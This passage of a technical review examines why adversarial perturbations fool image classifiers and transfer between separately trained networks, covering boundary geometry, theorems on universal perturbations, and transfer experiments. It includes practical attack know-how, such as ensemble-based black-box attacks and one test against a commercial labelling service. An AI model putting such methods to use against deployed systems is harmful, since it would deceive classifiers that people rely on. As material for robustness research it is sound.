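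Tramèr and colleagues counted perpendicular attack directions around single MNIST digits. They treated the loss as linear near the digit and asked how many perpendicular steps of length ε would each raise it by at least γ, an amount that they adjusted to produce as many misclassifications as possible. If g is the gradient of the loss, a step qualifies when its cosine with the gradient is at least

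a = γ / (ε‖g‖).

The squares of a vector's cosines with mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k such directions each have a cosine of at least a with the gradient, then ka² ≤ 1, so k is at most 1/a², rounded down. An attacker can reach this maximum, provided it doesn't exceed the number of input dimensions, by rotating the k directions until the gradient makes the same angle with each, as the diagonal of a cube does with its three edges. For a = 0.15, 1/a² is 44.4, so the maximum is 44. The preprint inverts the ratio for a, which would make attacks harder as the budget grew.

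Since a shrinks as the budget ε grows, doubling ε quadruples the number of directions. The number therefore depends on both the network and the budget. Tramèr and colleagues allowed an l2 norm of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 if the change is spread evenly, so these perturbations are clearly visible.

They ran the count on a pair of fully connected networks and a pair of convolutional ones. The source and target in each pair had different designs. The table gives averages per digit, and its last two columns show how often random mixtures of the directions, at the same norm of 5, fooled each model.

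| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Mixtures that fool the source | Mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable digits, the fully connected source network had more than 200 adversarial directions. More than half of that network's directions transferred, compared with about one in seven for the convolutional source. The ordinary gradient attack, which uses one direction, also transferred less often between the convolutional networks, at 68%.

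An equal mixture of the k directions is the gradient direction, so a mixture with positive weights can align much better with the gradient than any single direction does. This explains how mixtures could fool the convolutional target 63% of the time when so few of the individual directions did. If the weights had random signs and the loss were linear, about half of the mixtures would lower the loss, and a success rate of 99% would be impossible.

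Other search methods found far fewer directions. One restricted the search to the region around the digit where the network is exactly linear, and found an average of 2.58 directions on the fully connected source, of which 0.45 transferred. On DREBIN, a collection of Android software for testing malware detectors, the researchers looked for separate groups of at most ten binary features to flip. They found 42 successful groups on average, 22 of which also fooled a second network.

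In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) object to the MNIST count. Tramèr and colleagues constructed perpendicular vectors and then clipped the perturbed digits to the valid pixel range, which changes the vectors' directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 digits, no two vectors were still exactly perpendicular after clipping. They conclude that the earlier estimates of dimension are based on ill-defined subspaces. Vectors can span 44 dimensions without being perpendicular, so this doesn't prove the count wrong, but the directions may be less independent than the count implies.

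Paiton and colleagues avoid clipping by keeping every pixel in range throughout their search. The search finds the nearest error around an image, then the nearest error in a direction perpendicular to the first, then one perpendicular to both, and so on. For a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70 trained on CIFAR-10, they stopped the search at 50 perpendicular directions, which it reached for all 100 test images. On MNIST it found fewer than 30 for more than 95% of digits, largely because digits consist of nearly black and nearly white pixels, which leave little room for change.

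On CIFAR-10, moving each image by 0.25 along its first direction reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%, and moving it the same distance along its tenth reduced accuracy to 10.48%. At a distance of 0.5, accuracy was zero along each of the first ten directions. The boundary also stayed close between these directions. The researchers sampled 100 random mixtures per subspace and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. However, they excluded boundary points with invalid pixel values, which removed up to 60% of the sampled directions in the ordinary network, so the typical distance over all mixtures may be larger.

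Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples might lie in isolated pockets, and the new measurements are evidence against that. They provide less evidence about whether separate models are vulnerable in the same directions. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues trained networks from five random starts and found that the distances to errors for a given digit varied less between networks than between digits. But they compared the lengths of the perturbations, and two networks can have errors at the same distance in different directions.

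Paiton and colleagues found that in ordinary networks, the boundary near an image tends to bend away from it when they average the curvature over all directions. This is compatible with the 2017 curvature experiment, despite the apparent contradiction, because at every boundary point the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The 2017 method picks out the few directions in which the boundary curves towards many images at once, whereas Paiton and colleagues average over all directions, or over those that lead to the nearest errors around one image.

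*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions rises. Reaching a chosen wrong label requires moving the input only slightly farther than reaching any wrong label, and this extra distance shrinks as the dimension rises. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

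### Distances between two models' boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an attack has to overshoot to fool a second model, which counting directions doesn't show. They used MNIST and DREBIN, with two linear classifiers (a logistic regression and a support vector machine) and a neural network. From each test input they moved in a straight line until one model changed its label, then measured how far from that point, along the same line, the other model changed its label. They tried three kinds of line: towards the nearest test input of another class, along an attack on the first model, and towards a random point with another label.

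For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to the first one, on all three kinds of line. When both source and target were neural networks, an attack on an MNIST digit reached the source's boundary at an average distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary was 0.32 away from the source's. Overshooting by about 20% is therefore enough for a typical digit, and the budget of 5 allowed about 200%. This fits the 2013 experiments, in which enlarged perturbations transferred better.

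The models' agreement on ordinary lines between classes is unsurprising, since accurate models have to separate the same digits. The small gaps along attack directions and random lines are more informative, because no training data lie there to make the models agree. However, the gaps along attack directions were much larger when the support vector machine was the source, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the way their implementation splits a ten-class problem into separate two-class ones.

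These are averages for simple models on simple data. The two boundaries could still be far apart for some digits, and the averages don't apply to photographs, where distances and budgets are very different.

### Low-rank perturbations in newer networks

Some measurements on newer designs describe a different property. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, report that perturbations against ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a vision transformer have low rank. They treat each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixels and compare its singular values before and after an attack. On ImageNet, about 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero. When they rebuilt 1,000 perturbations from only the largest 20% of their singular values, the median norm needed for an attack rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

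This is the rank of a single perturbation treated as a matrix of pixels, whereas the 2016 experiment concerned the rank of a matrix made by stacking perturbations from many images. A pattern of horizontal stripes and a pattern of vertical stripes both have rank 1, but they can be perpendicular when treated as vectors. The perturbations for many images could therefore each have low rank without sharing any direction.

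Liu and colleagues also give a short proof that each gradient step lies in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are classes, because the step is a combination of the gradients of the class scores. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, far fewer than the number of pixels in an image. But those gradients change from image to image, and even from one step to the next, so the proof doesn't show that many images share a subspace either.

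Their attack experiments test more directly whether networks share vulnerable directions. They collected gradients from a reference model on a separate set of images and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on those gradients. They then attacked a different model using only the labels it output. The attack normally tries random directions, but they restricted it to directions the autoencoder could produce. With one common attack, the median perturbation needed fell from 1.63 to 1.07 against a vision transformer and from 2.05 to 1.40 against EfficientNet.

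Gradients from one network help an attacker search for errors in another, even when the second is a transformer. Part of the gain could come from smoother search directions, which might help against any image model. Because the experiment builds a new perturbation for every image, it is evidence for a common region to search, but not for a common vector.

### Directions that the classifier relies on

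If separately trained networks share vulnerable directions, the cause is probably something in the task or the data. Jetley and colleagues propose that networks use these same directions to classify. They repeated the curvature measurement for each class, using the boundary between that class and the others, and tracked how the class's score changed as they moved images along the most curved directions.

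For a NiN network trained on CIFAR-10, one direction looks like a faint pattern of diamond stripes. Adding enough of it to almost any photograph makes the network answer "frog", and so does subtracting it. Along another direction, frogs turn into something else. The curves for different photographs had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height, so the score is roughly a sum:

class score ≈ G(amount of the pattern) + H(everything else in the image).

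If G is large enough, it then determines the result whatever the photograph contains. This fits the finding, cited in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, that universal perturbations dominate the network's output. The survey suggests that small patterns can do this because networks are highly sensitive to fine, high-frequency detail. The sum also explains the dominant labels in the 2016 experiments, because each direction favours a particular class even when the search has no target class.

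To test whether classification depends on the same directions, Jetley and colleagues kept only the images' components in a chosen subspace. Several networks regained most of their accuracy with a fairly small number of the most curved directions, but did much worse with the flattest ones. The subspaces that preserved accuracy also contained most of the length of ordinary adversarial perturbations, including universal ones. An attack confined to a subspace that was useless for classification needed a much larger perturbation.

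Some of this is close to true by definition. Removing the parts of an image to which a network is insensitive hardly changes its output, so the sensitive parts are bound to preserve its answers. The more informative finding is that accuracy was nearly identical on training images and new images with only the most curved directions kept, and a gap opened only as less curved directions were added. The most vulnerable directions in these networks therefore generalized best, whereas they should generalize worst if the vulnerability came from overfitting to the training images. This suggests that the vulnerability is a systematic weakness.

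Jetley and colleagues conclude that a defence that discards the vulnerable directions must lose accuracy and leaves the network open to attack along the directions that remain. They tested this on AlexNet by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again before classification. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations built for the unprotected network had a fooling rate of 100% on that network and 41.65% after the resizing, though some of those label changes probably came from the blur. Making the perturbations ten times as long raised the rate to 88.30%. Their average length before this lengthening was about 64, against roughly 27,000 for the images, so even the longer perturbations were small by comparison.

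These tests don't establish the broader claim that robustness must always reduce accuracy. They show that the networks need certain directions, but not that they need to respond to them so steeply. A different network might use the same stripes as weak evidence for "frog" and require other evidence before changing its answer. Jetley and colleagues allow for this possibility. They attribute the problem to the network's response to the features, and call for networks that use those features in a more complicated way.

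## Proofs that shared directions produce shared errors

The measurements suggest that many images share vulnerable directions, but they don't establish how much sharing is needed for one small vector to fool most images. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved two theorems about this for a single network, one for flat decision boundaries and one for curved ones. Proofs about transfer between models need further assumptions about the data, the training or the models.

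### Flat boundaries

For an image x, let r(x) be the shortest vector that moves it onto the decision boundary. To keep the formulas short, the theorem sets the length of r(x) to 1 for every image. It has two assumptions:

- Some m-dimensional subspace contains nearly all of every boundary normal. In symbols, the projection of r(x) onto the subspace has length at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is small.
- The boundaries are flat enough that if a vector v has a component of at least 1 along the normal, in either direction, then x + v or x − v gets a new label. This must hold for every v up to the length ρ given below.

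There is then a vector v of length at most

ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)), with e ≈ 2.718,

such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of images. The length grows with the square root of m and does not depend on the number of pixels.

The proof draws a random vector of length ρ from the subspace. Its component along any one normal is typically about ρ/√m, and the formula sets ρ large enough for that component to reach 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. If a random vector has at least an 80% chance of changing the classifier's label for each image, then it changes the labels of at least 80% of the images on average. At least one vector must therefore change the labels of at least 80% of the images, and that vector is a universal perturbation.

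A linear classifier with L classes satisfies both assumptions, because its normals are differences between the classes' weight vectors and so span at most L − 1 dimensions. With two classes, m is 1, and for δ = 0.2 the formula gives a length of 8.2. Either adding or subtracting a vector of length 1 along the shared normal would fool the classifier on any given image, so the formula can give a much greater length than needed.

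### The flat theorem applied to CaffeNet

The 2016 estimate of 20,000 for random noise puts CaffeNet's nearest boundary about 51.5 away from a typical photograph. If the normals lay wholly in 100 dimensions, the theorem would guarantee a vector that fools 80% of images with a length of

51.5 × √(2.718 × 100) / 0.2 ≈ 4,200.

The perturbation Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found had a length of 2,000. Half of the proof's bound comes from a convenient inequality. In 100 dimensions, the component of a random vector along a given normal nearly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of the vector's length. Using that curve instead of the inequality gives a length of about 2,030.

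| Vector | Length | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Random, all dimensions | 20,000 | order-of-magnitude estimate for a typical image |
| Flat theorem, m = 100 | 4,200 | at least 80%, counting either sign |
| Same assumptions, bell curve | 2,030 | 80%, counting either sign |
| Random, from the top 100 singular vectors | 2,000 | 38%, measured |
| Result of the 2016 search | 2,000 | 85%, measured |

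The theorem counts an image as fooled if either v or −v changes its label, so the match between 2,030 and 2,000 is less impressive than it looks. With flat boundaries, a fixed vector might fool only half of those images, or 40% of all images, which is less than half the rate of the perturbation found by search.

The experimenters also chose the figure of 100 dimensions. The theorem requires a subspace that contains almost all of nearly every normal vector, and the 2017 paper acknowledges that for deep networks this subspace typically has more dimensions than there are classes. With m = 1,000, the bound for CaffeNet would be about 13,400.

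The images are also at different distances from their nearest boundaries. A random vector of length 2,000 typically moves an image only about 5 towards its nearest boundary, yet such vectors fooled 10% of images, so some boundaries must be much closer than 50 or far from flat. The bound of 4,200 also holds only if boundaries can be treated as flat out to about 80 times the distance to the nearest one.

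The 20,000 is a scale, not the length at which noise fools 80% of images. For a like-for-like comparison, the theorem's formula with m = 150,000 gives a vector length of about 165,000. Under these assumptions, confining the normals to 100 dimensions shortens the vector by a factor of √1,500, or about 39.

### Curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned to curvature because the flat theorem gives long vectors when m is large. Their curved theorem also concerns a single vector v, without the option of subtracting it. It puts no condition on the boundary normals.

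It assumes an m-dimensional subspace of directions along which the boundary bends towards the images. Take the plane that contains an image's normal and a random direction from the subspace. Within that plane, and out to distance ρ, the region with the image's label must lie inside a disc that touches the boundary at its nearest point. The number κ sets the minimum curvature, so a larger κ means a smaller disc. For almost every image, the condition may fail for at most a fraction β of the directions. Some vector of length at most

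ρ = (1/κ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 1/√κ

then changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of images. Lengths are again multiples of the distance to the boundary.

The term 1/√κ is roughly how far an image must move sideways to leave the disc. The other term accounts for random vectors that point partly away from the nearest boundary. It shrinks as m grows, because a random vector from a larger subspace is closer to perpendicular to any particular normal. A larger subspace therefore shortens the vector, provided the boundary still curves enough along most of its directions, whereas in the flat theorem it lengthens the vector.

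In the earlier example of a circular boundary, an image 1 unit inside a circle of radius 5 had to move 3 units sideways. That circle corresponds to κ = 0.1, for which 1/√κ is 3.2. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2 the other term adds 2.1, for a total of 5.3, compared with 82 from the flat theorem. (These figures use a disc of radius 1/(2κ), which follows from the theorem's inequality, although a caption in the paper gives 1/κ. The paper also prints the inequality that defines the curved model the wrong way round, but the proof uses the right one.)

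Even gentle curvature could account for the perturbation found on CaffeNet. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives a length of 2,000 if the disc's radius is about 3,300, or 64 times the distance to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not report κ for CaffeNet, so this calculation does not test the theorem.

They tested this numerically with LeNet on CIFAR-10, measuring the boundary's curvature near 1,000 validation images and averaging it over random directions in the subspace. The average was clearly positive when the subspace was small enough, which supports the theorem's assumption but does not establish it. The boundary could still bend the other way for many images and directions, and the curvature at one point does not determine the boundary's shape out to distance ρ. Random vectors from this subspace fooled nearly 85% of images, which is stronger evidence that the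 explanation is right for LeNet.

Jetley and colleagues point out that when a boundary bends away from the images on one side, it bends towards any images on the other side. Directions of negative curvature can therefore be just as dangerous, but for images of the opposite class.

### Shifting inputs between class means

The directions in these theorems come from one network's boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead take a direction from the data alone and ask which models it fools. Their theorem covers two-class models with the score

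f(x) = w·φ(x) + b,

where φ turns the input into a list of features and w holds the weights on those features. In a linear model the features are the pixels themselves, and in a quadratic model they include products of pixels. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer.

The attack moves each input a distance ε towards the other class, along the line between the average inputs of the two classes. It uses one vector for all inputs of one class and the opposite vector for the other. The theorem has two conditions:

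- **Alignment.** Let δ_φ be half the difference between the two classes' average features. The cosine between w and δ_φ, written Δ, must be positive and much larger than the model's error rate.
- **Pseudo-linearity.** Moving the input between the class means must also move its features mostly between their class means. The change in features is α times δ_φ plus β times a perpendicular vector of the same length. With labels y = ±1, the averages over the data must satisfy E(−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × E|β|.

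The 1 on the right comes from the fact that shifting the features by about δ_φ moves the average input from its class mean to the midpoint between the classes. The other term covers the worst case, in which the perpendicular movement pushes the score back towards the correct class.

The proof understates that worst case because it limits the cosine between w and the perpendicular vector to 1 − Δ, when the cosine can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). For a model with Δ = 0.51, the factor in front of E|β| should be 1.69 instead of 0.96. Linear models are unaffected because their β is zero.

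Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST 3s and 7s, using perturbations with an l2 length of 4, or about 0.14 per pixel if spread evenly. The correct digit remained obvious, though some images contained a faint trace of the other one.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Alignment Δ | Pseudo-linear by the original condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
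| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

Guessing between two classes would give about 50% accuracy, so the shift left three of the models little better than guessing. The convolutional network had the highest alignment but lost the least accuracy, so alignment alone doesn't predict vulnerability. This fits the theory, because the network's features did not preserve the direction of the shift well enough to meet the other condition.

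Every linear or quadratic model that lacked the alignment had low accuracy on this task. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that any accurate linear and quadratic classifiers for the task must share adversarial examples. For quadratic models, that conclusion relies on the original pseudo-linearity condition, and the paper doesn't show whether these models meet the stricter one.

The same kind of shift worked less consistently on other tasks. On all ten MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, accuracy ranged from 2% for the linear model to 66% for the convolutional network. On the DREBIN malware data, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features lowered accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

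These results go well beyond the theorem, which guarantees only a non-zero probability of fooling the model. One error in a million inputs would satisfy it. Accurate models that are easy to fool also do not necessarily share errors. Tramèr and colleagues built an altered version of the digits on which attacks do not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

### When training itself creates the shared direction

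*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) derives the shared direction from the data and the training process instead of assuming it. The inputs fall into k clusters in d-dimensional space. Each cluster has one of two labels, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network, in which each hidden unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. It is trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

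They prove that if training brings the loss low enough, the network approaches a solution that classifies new inputs well but is vulnerable to perturbations along one direction. The perturbation is the sum of the positive clusters' centres minus the sum of the negative clusters' centres, scaled to a length of order √(d/k). Subtracting it from positive inputs and adding it to negative ones changes the network's predicted label for nearly all of them, provided that both classes have a fair share of the clusters. The direction depends only on the clusters, so it is the same for every network that this training can approach, whatever its width or starting weights.

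A linear classifier shows why more clusters make the vector shorter. Suppose 25 cluster centres in 10,000 dimensions are perpendicular to each other, and each has length 100. A classifier whose weight vector is the signed sum of the centres divided by 10,000 gives each centre a score of +1 or −1. The weight vector has length 0.05, so a movement of 20 can bring any of those scores to zero. This movement combines small changes along all 25 centres.

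Frei and colleagues construct a more robust network for the same data, with a separate hidden unit for each cluster that stays inactive on inputs from the other clusters. In the example, a positive centre would have to move a distance of 50 for its score to reach zero, and this distance would not shrink with more clusters. Training is therefore biased towards a fragile solution even though a robust one exists.

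Here the weakness is systematic across inputs, networks and training runs, but the proof covers only two-layer networks and data that a linear classifier could separate. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) had earlier proved a result of similar scope. It showed that certain two-layer ReLU networks have adversarial directions that transfer to all other such networks and to all training inputs of a given class.

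### Bounds for transfer between models

Two accurate classifiers can share errors even if different images have no adversarial direction in common. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images from Gaussian random numbers. In many dimensions, if a region holds half of a Gaussian distribution, nearly all the rest lies within a distance of 2 from that region. A small change to the random numbers can therefore move most images into another class, and the generator's smoothness keeps the resulting change to the image small.

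Suppose a generator takes 400 numbers as input and never produces two images that are farther apart than their inputs. Its images have a typical length of 20, and two classifiers disagree on 5% of them. If no class is too large, the theorem implies that for at least 73% of images, some perturbation of length 2 changes both classifiers' labels. The perturbation can differ for every image, and an attacker who inspects only one model may not find it. It may also change what the image shows, in which case the new labels would be correct.

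The theorem also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues therefore accept that if small changes don't fool people, a smooth generator with many inputs cannot describe natural images.

Other bounds compare the models directly. *TRS* (2021) gives upper and lower limits on transfer in terms of the models' gradients and smoothness, and *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) extends the upper limit to models with different properties. The upper limit applies only to small budgets. Its original version contains the product of the budget, the largest gradient and the factor 1 + √((1 + S)/2), where S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. This factor is 2 for parallel gradients and 1.71 for perpendicular ones, so making gradients perpendicular may tighten the guarantee only slightly.

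In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an upper bound on an attack's expected loss on unseen target models, where a lower loss means a more successful attack. The bound is the sum of three terms, which measure the loss on the source models, how sharply that loss changes when the perturbed image changes slightly, and how much the source and target models differ. An attacker can reduce the first two but cannot compute the third without access to the targets. Zheng and colleagues therefore use source models with varied weaknesses, hoping that these include the target's.

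Jin and colleagues bound how much effect a universal perturbation loses when the target model has a known architecture but unknown weights. The loss is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the distributions of the two models' weights. Taken literally, this bound can't hold for separately trained models. Two independent runs of the same training procedure have the same distribution of weights, so the distance is zero, but a perturbation computed on one run can still exploit peculiarities that the other lacks. The argument is safer if it uses the average distance between the actual weights.

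*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the actual distance between weights and a measure of how much the models' training data differ. In federated learning, several participants train a model together without pooling their data. In the experiments, the attack success rate fell sharply as the distance between the attacker's and victim's weights grew. Attacks also lost more of their effect as the difference in the mix of classes increased, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. Distance between weights is less informative for unrelated networks, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs.

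Some guarantees cover a whole population of target models. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) proves that the share of models that give the attacker's chosen label is at least 1 − 2D/γ², where γ is the attack's margin of success in an ideal case and D is an upper bound on the models' average discrepancy from that case. If γ is 1, the attack is guaranteed to succeed on at least 80% of the models when D is 0.1, but the guaranteed share falls to zero when D is 0.5.

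No theorem could guarantee transfer for every learning task. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) constructs a task that, under certain limits on computing power, has neither a transferable attack nor a defence. A proof about rotated representations in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) also concerns attacks that can fail to transfer.

Only measurement can therefore show whether real networks meet the conditions for transfer, and the answer depends on the networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the image regions that different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. The similarity was consistently positive among adversarially trained classifiers, but near zero among ordinary classifiers and between the two groups. A standard gradient attack also transferred better among the adversarially trained classifiers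 than in the other pairings, even between different architectures.

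## Tests of transfer between separately trained models

In the standard transfer test, a researcher builds a perturbation on a source model and counts the errors it causes on a separately trained target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial images transfer, depending on the source, the target, the dataset and other factors. A single transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the perturbation budget and what the two models have in common.

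The ranking of two attacks can also depend on the metric. Some experiments measure the fooling rate, while others measure the transfer rate or the target model's accuracy under attack.

### Six ImageNet networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried each of their six universal perturbations from 2016, which changed each pixel value by at most 10, on the other five networks. The table gives the fooling rates, with the source network on the left.

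| Built on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
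| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled the other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images, while the one from VGG-F fooled VGG-16 on only 42.1%. The four highest rates between different networks, from 71.8% to 74.0%, came from two pairs with similar architectures. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ by three layers, and VGG-F and CaffeNet both have eight layers. No other pair exceeded 64.0%.

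The table has no row for random noise under the same size limit, so it doesn't show how much of each fooling rate is due to the search. The 10% rate for random vectors on CaffeNet can't serve as this baseline because those vectors had an l2 norm of 2,000. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 10 has a norm of about 3,900, and random noise with that norm would presumably fool more images.

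Comparisons within a column are safer because the target model stays the same. On VGG-F, the perturbation from CaffeNet had a fooling rate of 74.0% and the one from GoogLeNet 46.2%. Both perturbations had the same budget, so a general sensitivity of VGG-F to perturbations wouldn't explain the gap of 28 percentage points.

All six networks date from before 2016 and learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so these are old results from a fairly lenient test.

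### Overfitting to the source model

An attacker who searches longer on the source model does more damage to that model but may do less to others. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio compared attacks on four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starts, a third version with a different activation function, and Inception v4. Each test used 1,000 images and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16.

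The one-step attack transferred between different networks at rates of 47% to 59%, and an attack with many small steps transferred at 30% to 46%. A third attack, which also took many steps but moved towards the class to which the source model gave the lowest probability, transferred at only 9% to 15%. The order was reversed on the source model itself, where the least-likely-class attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

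Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks may overfit to the source model's parameters, though they didn't investigate further. On this explanation, the first gradient reflects whatever the source has learned about the image, including things that most networks learn. Each later step follows the source's gradient at a new point. Because the attack is optimized against only one network, once it has exploited the weaknesses that most networks share, it can raise the loss further only by exploiting details specific to the source.

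But part of the difference comes from the scoring rule. The transfer rate counts only images on which the attack fooled the source model, and the one-step attack fooled the source on fewer images, presumably the easier ones. The last column below estimates how many of the 1,000 images both copies of Inception v3 classified correctly before each attack and incorrectly after it. This estimate assumes that the source still misclassified the 220 or so images it had gotten wrong before the attack.

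| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate to the other copy | Images newly wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 65% | 56% | about 240 |
| Many steps | 78% | 46% | about 260 |
| Many steps, least likely class | 100% | 13% | about 100 |

By this estimate, the ordinary many-step attack did no worse than the one-step attack. Its transfer rate is lower because it fooled the source model on about 130 more images. The other copy's error rates over all the perturbed images, 52% for one step and 51% for many, are consistent with this. The least-likely-class attack transferred badly, with an error rate of 32% on a network that misclassifies about 22% of unperturbed images.

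The literature hasn't settled whether many-step attacks transfer well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, cite work on both sides, including a claim that these attacks transfer well if their gradients are properly guided.

A larger perturbation budget helped every attack that Kurakin and colleagues tried. When they doubled it from 8 to 16, the number of successes on the source model rose by less than 1%, because the attacks already succeeded on nearly every image they could. But the number that transferred rose by more than 20%.

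### Averaging over several source models

If a search overfits because it has only one source model, the attacker can use several and look for a perturbation that raises their average loss, just as a universal attack raises the average loss over several images. Anything peculiar to one network then has less effect on the perturbation.

The linear example from the first section shows how much this can help. There, two models' gradients had a cosine of 0.2, so a perturbation built on one had a fifth of its full effect on the other. Suppose that any two models have gradients of equal length with cosine c. The average of k such gradients has a cosine of

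c / √(1/k + (1 − 1/k)c)

with the gradient of a new model. For c = 0.2 this is 0.20 with one source, 0.32 with four, 0.40 with 16 and 0.43 with 64. It never exceeds √0.2, or about 0.45, because averaging removes what is peculiar to the sources but can't supply what is peculiar to the target.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer between five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). They used 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When they computed the perturbations using one network, the other networks' accuracy on the perturbed images was 5% to 39%. When they used four networks, the fifth network's accuracy was at most 6%, even though the perturbations were smaller, with a typical change of about 17 per pixel value instead of 23.

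Later work supports this. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), a many-step attack built using four networks succeeded 86.6% to 91.3% of the time on three others. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) contrasts the same kind of result with Kurakin and colleagues' conclusion that models have some indirect protection from many-step attacks. That protection seems to depend on the attacker using only one source model.

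Extra sources also help when the target has learned a different task. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) used four ImageNet networks as sources and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10. The basic version of the attack reduced a bird species classifier's accuracy to 29.2%, but a house number classifier still had 85.9% accuracy, possibly because house numbers have little in common with ImageNet photographs.

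### Requiring a specific wrong label

Transfer is much rarer when the target has to give a label that the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues picked a label for each photograph that was far from the true one. When they used a single source network to make the perturbations, other networks gave the chosen label to only 0% to 4% of the perturbed images, though the source network gave it to all of them.

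With four sources, the rate on the fifth network rose to between 11% and 46%, when the perturbation typically changed each pixel value by about 30. The rates were highest on the held-out ResNets, from 38% to 46%, but two of the four sources in those tests were also ResNets. The rate was 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet, which had no closely related network among the sources.

Liu and colleagues changed one photograph by varying amounts along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and plotted the label that each of five networks gave. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline on all five. Farther out, the networks gave different labels, and none gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere on the plot. Separately trained networks may therefore have similar boundaries around the correct label but different labels beyond them, which would help explain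 why errors transfer more readily than specific wrong labels.

"Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks" also found that different networks' gradients were almost perpendicular. Perturbations probably still transfer often because they are large. A typical change of 23 per value gives an l2 length of about 8,900 on a 224 by 224 colour image. If the nearest boundary is flat and 50 away, a perturbation of that length crosses it when its cosine with the shortest direction to the boundary is only 0.006. A random direction typically has a cosine of 0.003, so a gradient could be almost perpendicular to that direction, just twice as well aligned as noise, and still transfer.

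Gaussian noise never produced a chosen label in these experiments, so tests that require a specific label have a baseline near zero, and even a modest success rate is good evidence of a shared weakness. Many untargeted tests have no such baseline. By 2018, untargeted success rates on ImageNet were close to the maximum, while targeted rates were so low that *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) counted an attack as successful if the chosen label was among the target model's top five predictions.

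Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know. Of the images built using four source models, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content and 18% received labels close to the target label. For images built using VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged by eye which labels counted as close.

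### CLIP encoders and the models built on them

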